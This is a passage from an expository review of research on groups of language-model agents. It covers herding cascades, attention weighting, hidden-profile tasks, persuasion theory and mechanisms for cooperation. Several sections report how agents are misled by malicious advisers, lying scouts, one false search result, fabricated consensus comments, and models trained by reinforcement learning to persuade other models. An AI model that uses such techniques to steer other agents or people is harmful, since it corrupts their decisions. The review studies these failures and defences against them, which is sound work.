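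To test whether cascades corrected themselves, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent ranking. In the human data, the later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation with that ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, the correlation sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. The worlds ended after 720 agents, so a correction could still have come later.

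A lack of change means different things for different models. GPT-5's worlds stayed fairly close to its independent judgment, so there was less to correct, while Gemma 3 4B's worlds stayed far from its own. Failing to correct a wrong cascade is not necessarily irrational, since the perfectly rational agents in the 1992 model never leave one without new information. People may have corrected theirs because they kept acting partly on their own tastes.

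The task also had no right answer. The prompt asked agents whether they would recommend a song to others, and a high count is some evidence that others will like it. But the hits differed so much between worlds that most of the count reflects chance early choices, and an agent that understood this would give the count less weight.

### Which models herded less

Non-reasoning models diverged from independent judgment 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence, and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people. Four of the five reasoning models, all but GPT-5 nano, diverged less than every non-reasoning model.

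Models with higher scores on a general index of capability also herded less. The rank correlation between the score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Most of the reasoning models also had high scores, so it is hard to tell whether reasoning or general capability mattered. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, diverged less under strong influence than Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored higher but did not use reasoning. GPT-5 nano had the same score as DeepSeek-R1 but diverged more. Running the same model with reasoning on and off would be a cleaner test. The study does not include the strongest models of autumn 2026.

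Lowering the temperature of the non-reasoning models from 1.0 to 0.7 didn't reduce herding. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced divergence under strong influence for every model, and the average fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Unpredictability fell only slightly, from 0.0239 to 0.0201. The limit on reading therefore accounts for part of the herding, but the counts had a large effect even when agents could read 12 songs.

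Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark because the human and model experiments differed. People listened to the music, chose how many songs to sample, and downloaded songs, whereas the models recommended them. When the songs were not in order of popularity, people saw a grid and the models saw a list. Only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the cause of any gap between the human and model results.

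Position in the list could affect the comparison in the other direction. Even without counts, people strongly preferred songs near the top, while most models picked about equally from all positions. Under strong influence, people may therefore have seemed to herd partly because they read from the top. If so, the difference between people and models is larger than the study found. Listing the least popular songs first would separate the two effects.

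### How much a large group really knows

In the Music Lab, agents could see 48 titles but read only four songs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a general model around this kind of limit in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*. They distinguish exposure, the messages that reach an agent, from realised influence, the weight each sender has in the agent's next estimate. In Morris DeGroot's classical model (1974), the two are the same because each agent repeatedly replaces its estimate with a weighted average of the estimates it hears, and the network fixes the weights.

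Liu and colleagues give each sender j a score s_ij for each reader i. The score is i's exposure to j multiplied by j's social power, a measure of centrality that is higher for a sender whom other influential agents hear. The realised influence of j on i is then

C_ij = s_ij^(1/β) / Σ s_ik^(1/β),

where the sum runs over all the senders k. The parameter β is the width of attention. (This is the logit formula again, with the logarithm of the score as the payoff and 1/β as the precision.) Suppose that a reader has three sources with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At β = 1 their influence is 60%, 30% and 10%. At β = 0.25 it is about 94%, 6% and 0.1%, and at β = 3 it is 43%, 34% and 23%.

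After many rounds of discussion, the group's average estimate is a weighted sum of the agents' original estimates, with weights q that add up to 1. If the original estimates are independent and equally accurate, the group is as accurate as a simple average of 1/Σq² of them, a number called the effective sample size.

For example, if one of 100 agents has half the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, then Σq² = 0.5² + 99 × (0.5/99)² = 0.2525, so the group is worth about four independent opinions. It would still be worth only about four with 10,000 agents if one of them had half the weight. The last section showed that correlated errors limit what a larger group can achieve, but here the agents' original errors are independent and the limit comes only from the weights.

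Liu and colleagues prove results for very narrow and very wide attention:

- With narrow attention, the effective sample size is at most 8, whatever the size of the group. This requires one agent to be the top source for everyone else. It also requires β to be small compared with the gap between each reader's top two scores. If the top source always scores at least twice as high as the next and nobody has more than 21 sources, β must be below about 0.19.
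- With very wide attention, the effective sample size equals the size of the group, but only if influence can run both ways along every link and every agent has the same number of contacts.

The second result requires more than wide attention, because an agent with many contacts also influences many others. In a star network, 99 agents hear only a central agent, which hears all of them. The central agent ends up with exactly half the weight, as in the example above, even if it listens to all 99 equally.

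### A price on attention

To prevent this concentration, Liu and colleagues give each sender a price, which starts at 1. Readers divide each sender's influence by its price and rescale the results to add up to 1. After each round, the software multiplies each sender's price by the total attention that sender received. This total averages 1 across senders, so the price rises for senders that received more attention than average and falls for those that received less.

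Suppose 100 agents each give 90% of their attention to the same sender and divide the rest equally among the other 99. The popular sender receives 90 units of attention, so its price rises to 90, while each other sender's price falls to about 0.1. In the next round, every sender has 1% of each reader's attention. When readers divide their attention differently from one another, the prices need several rounds to settle. If they settle completely, every agent's original estimate has the same weight and the effective sample size equals the number of agents.

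Prices can't help a reader with only one source, because the reader gives that source all its attention at any price. In the star network, the rule would work only if the outer agents could also give weight to their own estimates. Equal weights are best only when the agents are equally accurate. Liu and colleagues describe a version for unequal accuracy, but it requires knowing how accurate each agent is.

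They tested the theory mainly with copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model. In one task, 24 agents each held a different clue to a puzzle. In another, 16 agents played Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. They put a confidently wrong agent at the centre of the puzzle network and the werewolf at the centre of the other. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points in the puzzles and 61 in Werewolf. With narrow attention, updating the prices once per round raised accuracy from 10% to 61% in the puzzles but only from 5% to 18% in Werewolf, where the discussions were shorter.

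The researchers set β themselves, so these experiments don't measure how widely a language model spreads its attention. The software calculated the weights and showed each agent only messages from the smallest set of senders whose weights made up 90% of the total. The results therefore apply to systems that filter messages by the sender's prominence. They also depend on who is prominent. The collapse disappeared when the researchers removed the mistaken source from the centre, and narrow attention might have helped if a well-informed agent had been there instead. Wide attention would also not be enough if agents failed to share facts that only they knew.

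In a simpler test, the agents estimated a number and were instructed to keep some weight on their original estimate. The theory predicted the groups' estimates fairly well, explaining 74% of the variance. Liu and colleagues also report that the gap between the agents and the theory stayed below its theoretical limit in all 254 cases. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they calculated each limit from the largest error in the same run, and their theorem guarantees that the gap never exceeds a limit calculated that way.

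### Predicting a cascade from one agent

A developer might want to know before deployment whether a group of agents will start a cascade. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) predicted cascades by questioning one agent at a time. They used Mistral 7B, a small open model, and four political posts. They told the agent to maximise engagement, showed it a post, said that m of the k peers it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would reshare it. They repeated this 200 times for each combination of m and k, for a total of about two million queries per post.

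The agent's answers depended on more than the fraction of contacts who had shared. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. This makes sense if the other 80 had not seen the post. If they had seen it and declined, 20 shares and 80 refusals would be stronger evidence against sharing than 2 shares and 8 refusals.

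A post's content affected sharing most among agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it supported gun rights, and at most 23% of the time if it was any of the other posts.

In the simulated networks, an agent decided again whenever more of its contacts shared. If f(m, k) is the probability of sharing at a single decision, the probability that an agent has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

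1 − (1 − f(1, k))(1 − f(2, k)) … (1 − f(m, k)).

Repeated exposure makes an agent much more likely to share a post. An agent with a 10% chance of sharing at each of five decisions has a 41% chance of sharing overall. Baumann and Starnini put this overall probability into an existing theory of cascades on networks and compared the predictions with full simulations of 1,000 language-model agents. The theory closely predicted the final size of the cascades and how many agents had to share a post at the start for it to spread through the network. One post, about defunding the police, spread slightly more easily than predicted.

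The predictions failed when the researchers ignored the number of contacts and used an average response for each fraction. In a network with a few highly connected agents, the average predicted that almost any starting group would set off a large cascade, but in the full simulations 6% to 15% of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the network. On a sparse network, the average failed to predict a large cascade for the gun-rights post. A response measured in one large group and applied to every agent also gave poor predictions.

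The full measurement unsurprisingly succeeded, since the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. The failure of the simpler measurements is more informative, because earlier studies measured agents in only one kind of group. Baumann and Starnini tested one model with one prompt. Agents that had memories or knew who had shared the post would require more measurements. The Music Lab would be even harder to measure, because each agent there saw 48 counts at once. Nobody could measure every combination, so a researcher would have to guess which features of the list affect the agent's choice.

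## Pooling private information and judging sources

In the Music Lab, agents could see what others had chosen but not why. Agents that exchange messages can also pass on the facts behind their choices. A group may then ignore the one member who knows something decisive, or it may believe a source that is mistaken or lying.

Psychologists study the first failure with hidden profiles, which are group tasks where the facts everyone shares favour the wrong option and the facts held by single members favour the right one. The table shows a shortened example from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025). Four agents choose between three places of refuge without being told that their information differs.

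| Fact | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West City: across a bridge, hotels with supplies | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| East Town: through a tunnel, shelter and volunteers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| North Hill: by driveway or trails, mudslide on the trails, school without privacy | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| The river is just below the bridge | ✓ | | | |
| A dam upstream is about to release water | | ✓ | | |
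| A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | | | ✓ | |
| A massive fire is blocking the supply truck | | | | ✓ |

Agents 1 and 2 together know that the river will soon cover the bridge, and Agents 3 and 4 together know that there is probably a fire at the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which is still accessible by the driveway. But none of the four private facts looks decisive alone, and Agent 2 has little reason to mention the dam unless someone else brings up the river.

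Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. After discussion, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. People have the same difficulty, but to a lesser degree. On three of the tasks, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5% and GPT-4.1's from 0.8% to 23.3%. When given all the facts, people scored 60.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 73.3%.

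GPT-4.1 also wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept only tasks that it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved without them. This selection guarantees a large gap between GPT-4.1's accuracy before discussion and its accuracy with all the facts, but it doesn't explain why discussion closed so little of that gap.

Anthropic ran a similar test in August 2026. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, with 400 episodes per model. The better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, but in 17% to 36% with the other models. Single agents that held every fact chose correctly nearly 100% of the time. If four agents voted at random, the better option would get at least three votes in 5/16 (31%) of episodes, so the other models' groups ranged from worse than chance to slightly better.

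Anthropic concludes that more intelligent models perform better. Li and colleagues tested older models and found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when given all the facts reliably predicted how well groups did. A group of Mythos 5 agents mostly avoided the failure, but one high score isn't enough to tell whether that was due to general capability or something more specific in the model's training.

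### Why private facts stay private

To find out whether agents were failing to share facts or failing to combine them, Li and colleagues made every agent post everything it knew in the first round. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could therefore combine the facts once they saw them. Only asking agents to share everything was much less effective, and GPT-4.1 reached just 46.7% on the three tasks that people also did.

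Forced disclosure is practical when each agent has eight facts, but not when it has weeks of work in its memory. A lighter procedure gave agents two rounds to each share one or two relevant facts and name a reason the leading option might be wrong. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 72.7%.

Agents can also withhold their disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a team in which nearly everyone starts out wrong. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's view anyway with probability c, and if it does, it also adopts that view privately with probability a. If it speaks up, others may reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which reconsidering leads agents to the right answer. The correct minority grows if

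(1 − c)γ > ca, or equivalently c < γ/(γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, correction and conversion to the majority balance when agents withhold dissent about 55% of the time. If they withhold it 30% of the time, correction (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42) outweighs conversion (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). If they withhold it 70% of the time, conversion (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35) outweighs correction (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18).

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by comparing each agent's answers to the group with its private answers. On their own hidden-profile task and two of three other benchmarks, discussion helped less the further a team's withholding rate exceeded its critical rate. In a follow-up with four models, forcing agents always to conform removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Forcing them always to state their private opinions helped only GPT-4o-mini. The other three, including Gemini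 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private, so withholding did not limit their performance.

Reasoning models withheld their opinions less often but adopted the majority's view more often. Discussion helped more when reasoning was switched off. As with herding, adopting the majority's view isn't necessarily an error, but the reasoning models also tended to share only the evidence that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini shared enough evidence with the group more often but used it less well.

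In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used a program to direct the discussion. After each message, it might prompt the agent that had spoken least to give new evidence, or the agent that disagreed most to challenge the leading answer. On the tasks from Li and colleagues, average accuracy across 12 models was 83% with the program and 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 100% with the program and 43% in a fixed order. The two conditions may not have used the same tasks. The directed scores are all multiples of 1/45, while the fixed-order scores are multiples of 1/195, which would fit 65 tasks run three times each.

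### Sources that mislead

In Anthropic's test of the opposite failure, a listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. Four scripted scouts report overlapping parts of the truth, and one lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision. Nobody warns the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

Anthropic compares the listener with two policies. One trusts everyone and averages all the reports, while the other excludes the liar once its reports have contradicted those of two other scouts. Suppose traffic moves at 40 km/h on one route and 50 km/h on another. Two honest scouts report 40 km/h for the slower route and the liar reports 80, so the average is about 53 km/h. The trusting policy therefore takes the slower route, while the policy that has excluded the liar takes the faster one.

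Newer models came closer to the policy that learns who lies. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

Misleading advice also works in more realistic tasks. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best deal among listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. Without advice, they solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice from another model raised their success rate by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6 points.

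When Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the advised actions, every model on average rated helpful advice positively and malicious advice negatively. The models could often recognise bad advice, but they did not reliably act on that judgment. Search results can also mislead models. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a single false page at the top of the results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though the model had unlimited access to truthful pages.

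An agent may also be misled about what its own group thinks. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) had nine models decide 480 cases, first alone and then after reading vague comments that hinted at a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 61.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 77.0% to 29.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Neutral comments had little effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash. When it saw the other agents' private answers, it corrected 94.6% of the answers that the misleading comments had changed from right to wrong.

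Sheshanarayana and colleagues also found that agents often misjudged what the others privately thought. But the researchers, not the agents who gave the private answers, had written the comments, so an agent that took the comments at face value drew a reasonable conclusion from false evidence.

### Why one level of trust is not enough

Suppose the shared facts make option A 80% likely to be right. One member then reports a fact that, if true, makes option B 95% likely. A listener who thinks the report is true with probability t, and otherwise ignores it, gives B a probability of

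0.95t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.75t.

The listener switches to B if t is above 0.4. If t is 0.6 for every lone report, the listener follows both the informed member and the liar. If t is 0.2, it ignores both. Changing an agent's general scepticism therefore only trades one failure, believing the liar, for the other, ignoring the informed member.

The same trade-off appears in the experiments. Robinson and colleagues' averages imply that ignoring all advice would gain the models 40.6 points with a malicious adviser and lose them 19.9 with a helpful one. Taking advice as these models did is therefore better only if fewer than about a third of advisers are malicious (19.9/60.5). In Li and colleagues' groups, prompting one of the four agents to be adversarial raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

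Mythos 5 did best on both of Anthropic's tests, which a general shift towards trust or suspicion would not explain. A listener can judge a report partly by whether it conflicts with something that others can check. Agent 2's fact about the dam adds to what the group knows without contradicting it, while the lying scout eventually contradicts two others about the same route. A listener could therefore accept new facts but stop trusting sources that others contradict. This rule fails if the liar reports only what nobody else can see. The listener then needs to know the source's motives or record, and reputation systems can supply the record.

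Robinson and colleagues built a program that keeps a separate estimate for each adviser. It updates this estimate by Bayes's rule, using the agent's own ratings of the advice, and weighs the result against how well the agent could do alone. The program restored performance to about the level without advice when the adviser was malicious, and kept most of the benefit when the adviser was helpful.

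### A prosecutor who never lies

Detecting lies does not protect a listener from a source that tells the truth selectively. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge, who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. In the version used in *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the judge considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so the judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely.

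The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, tells the judge the method, and must report the result honestly. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation leads to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can do better with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. The result is then incriminating in

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

of cases. Half of these defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them. No honest test can secure more convictions, because at least half of those convicted must be guilty and only 30% of defendants are.

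The judge understands the test perfectly but gains nothing from it. Half of the convictions are wrong, so the judge is right in 70% of cases, the same accuracy as acquitting everyone would give.

People and models do not always follow Bayes's rule, and the prosecutor's best test depends on how the judge departs from it. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe a formula known as Grether's model:

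posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if innocent. Bayes's rule is the case α = β = 1. A judge with β above 1 over-reacts to evidence, one with β below 1 under-reacts, and one with α below 1 neglects the prior. The judge will convict only if the test incriminates at most a fraction (3/7)^(α/β) of innocent defendants. The table gives the results for α = 1 when the prosecutor knows β and designs the test accordingly.

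| Judge | Innocent defendants incriminated | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reacts, β = 2 | 65% | 76% | 54% |
| Follows Bayes's rule, β = 1 | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| Under-reacts, β = 0.5 | 18% | 43% | 87% |

The under-reacting judge is right most often, because the prosecutor has to provide stronger evidence. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) similarly finds that a little uncertainty about the signal leads the prosecutor to reveal more. But if the prosecutor wrongly expects a Bayesian judge and uses the 3/7 test, the under-reacting judge acquits everyone and is right only 70% of the time.

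Too much caution can also make evidence useless. Another formula in the paper by Cheng and colleagues takes a weighted average of the Bayesian belief and a reference belief, such as the prior. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.3 and a judge gives it more than 5/7 of the weight, the judge would acquit even when the evidence made guilt certain.

### How models respond to evidence

Cheng and colleagues tested models as judges using records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They told models to follow Bayes's rule, to stay close to a reference belief, or to over-react to evidence. They divided each trial's evidence into three rounds, with the most incriminating evidence first in one condition and last in the other. The table shows the percentage of convictions after the first round in these two conditions, in that order.

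| Model | Bayes's rule | Close to a reference belief | Over-reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.0 / 21.9 | 26.1 / 2.5 | 87.8 / 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.0 / 44.7 | 37.3 / 4.9 | 97.6 / 57.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.5 / 11.6 | 6.8 / 0.0 | 88.0 / 41.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.5 / 56.1 | 97.5 / 49.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 / 31.2 | 41.0 / 9.0 | 73.5 / 53.9 |

The first three models became much more cautious when told to stay close to a reference belief, but GPT-OSS-120B did not when it saw incriminating evidence first. The judge has seen different evidence at that point, so the difference within each pair is not an error.

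The order in which a Bayesian judge sees the evidence should not affect the verdict once the judge has seen all of it. Cheng and colleagues report that models convicted more often when the most incriminating evidence came first, even when told to follow Bayes' rule. They interpret this as a bias towards early evidence. They also cite a sharp fall in convictions when weaker evidence followed, but a Bayesian judge might also change its verdict if the later evidence favoured the defendant. Only the difference after the third round, when the models had seen all the evidence, clearly shows a bias.

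In trials with roughly independent pieces of evidence, the larger models' stated beliefs correlated moderately with the calculated Bayesian beliefs. The calculation relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of how strong each piece of evidence was, but people largely agreed with these ratings. Training three small models to follow the formulas reduced their average error by 26.5% on parameter values outside the training range.

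### Models as persuaders

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had seven models try to persuade Llama 3.1 8B of a claim, using 475 cases from collections of human arguments and debates. Llama gave its stance on a seven-point scale. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 moved that stance towards the claim by 0.23 points on average and GPT-4o by 0.06. Over three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 moved it by 1.27 points and GPT-4o by 0.62.

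With only one message, the choice of receiver mattered more than the choice of persuader. DeepSeek-R1 shifted Qwen 2.5 7B's stance by 0.71 points and Mistral 7B's by 1.48. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model with no training in persuasion, shifted Mistral's by 1.21, so most of Mistral's shift comes from how easily it changes its stance. Reinforcement learning against the Llama receiver raised Llama 3.2 3B's three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38 points. Its gain against Mistral, which it had not faced in training, rose from 1.34 to 1.67.

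These experiments are only loosely related to the prosecutor's problem, because the persuader can write anything and doesn't commit in advance to a rule for what to reveal. Many of the claims are also matters of opinion, so there is no way to check whether the receiver's beliefs became more accurate. The Old Bailey experiments are more closely related. Cheng and colleagues trained small models as prosecutors and found that practising against varied judges produced 2.5% to 12% more change in belief than practising only against Bayesian ones.

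### Framing the prior

A persuader can also influence what the receiver believes before any evidence arrives. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) defines a framing as a message that is the same whatever the facts are, such as an advertising slogan. The framing gives the receiver a new prior, which the receiver then updates by Bayes's rule.

Suppose the prosecutor's opening speech makes the judge think that 40% of defendants are guilty, while the true figure is still 30%. The test can now incriminate two-thirds of innocent defendants, and the conviction rate rises from 60% to 77%.

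Framing is riskier if the prosecutor can't adjust the test. With the 3/7 test, a judge whose prior is 0.29 instead of 0.30 thinks that a defendant with an incriminating result is only 49% likely to be guilty, so convictions fall from 60% to zero. Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps can occur whenever the signal is fixed, and that finding even an approximately optimal framing is then computationally hard in general. If the sender chooses the framing and the signal together, small errors in predicting the prior reduce its expected utility only slightly.

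The researchers also tested whether models can predict the effect of a framing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 read a real outdoor brand's slogan and product description. The clothes could be chic or functional, and durable or not, and each model estimated ten times how likely fashion-conscious customers would find each of the four combinations. The researchers derived comparable estimates from 55 people, who judged which of two descriptions those customers would find more likely. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to people's, and Claude's ranked the four combinations in the same order as people's.

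Both the people and the models were guessing what someone else would believe, so the agreement doesn't show that the slogan changes anyone's mind. Predicting the effect is easier if the customer has delegated the purchase to a language model, because the seller could test thousands of slogans on the same model before choosing one.

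## Rules that make cooperation pay

The operator of a platform where agents interact can rarely choose the agents' models, prompts or goals, but can choose the rules. A cooperation mechanism is an addition to a game, such as repetition or enforceable contracts, that makes cooperation a possible equilibrium. The players do not have to care about each other, because the mechanism changes which moves give them the highest payoff.

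*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such mechanisms: repetition, mediation, contracts and reputation. The first three are easy to work out for the prisoner's dilemma in the table at the start, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

### Repetition, a mediator and a contract

Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and both players use grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. A player who keeps cooperating expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ) points. A player who defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later one, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.8, the value in most of Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, the expected totals are 10 points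 for cooperating and 7 for defecting.

A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a rule that all players know in advance. Here the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
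| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting and is better if the other player delegates too, so it is weakly dominant. This depends on the mediator defecting for a lone delegator. If it cooperated instead, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and a defector could earn 3 against a delegator.

Under a contract, the players agree on payments that depend on their actions. Suppose the contract makes a defector pay 2 to the other player. A cooperator then gets 2 whatever the other player does, either from mutual cooperation or from the defector's payment. A defector gets 1, either as 3 − 2 or, if both defect, as 1 − 2 + 2. Cooperation is therefore dominant, as it would be with any payment above 1.

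### Reputation with changing partners

Under a reputation rule, players change partners every round and see a record of what their new partner did before. A player that defects can then lose the cooperation of players it has never met.

A defection in the record is hard to interpret. Suppose Ann defected against Bob. If Bob had always behaved well, Ann exploited him. But if Bob had earlier exploited Carol, Ann may have been punishing him, and others should not hold it against her. To tell which, Ann's next partner needs Bob's record as well, and perhaps Carol's. A rule called standing deals with this by labelling each player good or bad. Everyone starts as good, and a good player becomes bad by failing to cooperate with a good partner. Players cooperate only if both are good.

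Tewolde and colleagues tested two kinds of record. The simpler one shows the partner's recent rounds. The fuller one also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done, what those players' partners had done, and so on.

### One theorem for four mechanisms

Some games have a Nash equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other combination of actions. Tewolde and colleagues prove that in any such game, players can get those better payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium under mediation or contracts. The same is true under repetition or the fuller kind of reputation if another round is likely enough. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the strategies remain best responses from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches, so no player relies on a threat it would not want to carry out. For the simpler reputation record, and for records that go back only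 a few rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove only the weaker result that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium.

The proofs all use strategies that resemble grim trigger. The players follow the better combination until someone departs from it, and then they switch to the bad equilibrium.

But mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Under repetition, a player who expects constant defection should defect. In the table above, delegating to the mediator and defecting both earn 1 against a defector. A player who expects the other to refuse the contract gains nothing by signing it. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not whether a language model will cooperate.

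It also covers only the players' own payoffs. If the players are two competing sellers, a contract that penalizes undercutting is a cartel agreement that harms their customers.

### Six models and four dilemmas

The experiment used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games:

- In the public goods game, three players each contribute one unit or nothing, and the multiplier is 1.5.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that number. Otherwise the lower player earns the lower number plus 2, and the higher player earns the lower number minus 2. Naming 4 is the best reply to 5, 3 is the best reply to 4, and so on down to 2.
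- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides, without seeing that choice, whether to share the proceeds.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. None is among the strongest models of autumn 2026. The prompts told each model to maximise its own total points and labelled the actions A0, A1 and so on. The models played in every combination, three times each, and made over 50,000 decisions. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and they then played under the winning design.

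The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
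| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the five newer models nearly always defected, including the two that did not use reasoning. The non-reasoning models studied by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cooperated more, but they had not been told to maximise their own points, as the newer models were. The newer models may just be following that instruction.

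GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in the games other than public goods. Given its instructions, this was an error rather than a preference. It sometimes identified one action as dominant and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

Tewolde suggests in a later essay, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what they change and use that to decide well. A contract visibly changes the payoffs. With a mediator, the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, it has to interpret a history, make a prediction and choose a response. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation, since 58% of it under reputation mentioned uncertainty about the other players, far more than under any other mechanism.

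Under the reputation rule, the models other than Gemini also defected between 50% and 100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, when nobody had a record yet. After that, they defected against 80% to 100% of partners who had just defected. But they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history.

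The contracts' lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts average 0.78 and mediation 0.77. With three players, if a mediator contributed on behalf of only two delegators, they would get 1 each and the third player could earn 2 by staying out, compared with 1.5 for joining. The mediator must therefore contribute only if all three delegate, so a single agent that stays out and defects leaves everyone with 1. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, whereas nearly all agents signed the winning contracts.

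A model can lose points by signing a contract, because the payments only move points between players. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than it would have earned under full cooperation. These figures varied widely between the three repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

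The ranking nearly reverses in the stag hunt, which was run as a check. In this game, cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator, so players need some confidence in each other but no extra incentive. Out of a possible 5 points, the models averaged 4.96 with the simpler reputation record, 4.79 with repetition, 4.71 with mediation and 4.33 with contracts. The models could evidently use a history when they needed only reassurance from it, but they had more trouble when cooperation depended on punishing the right players.

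### Did more information do harm?

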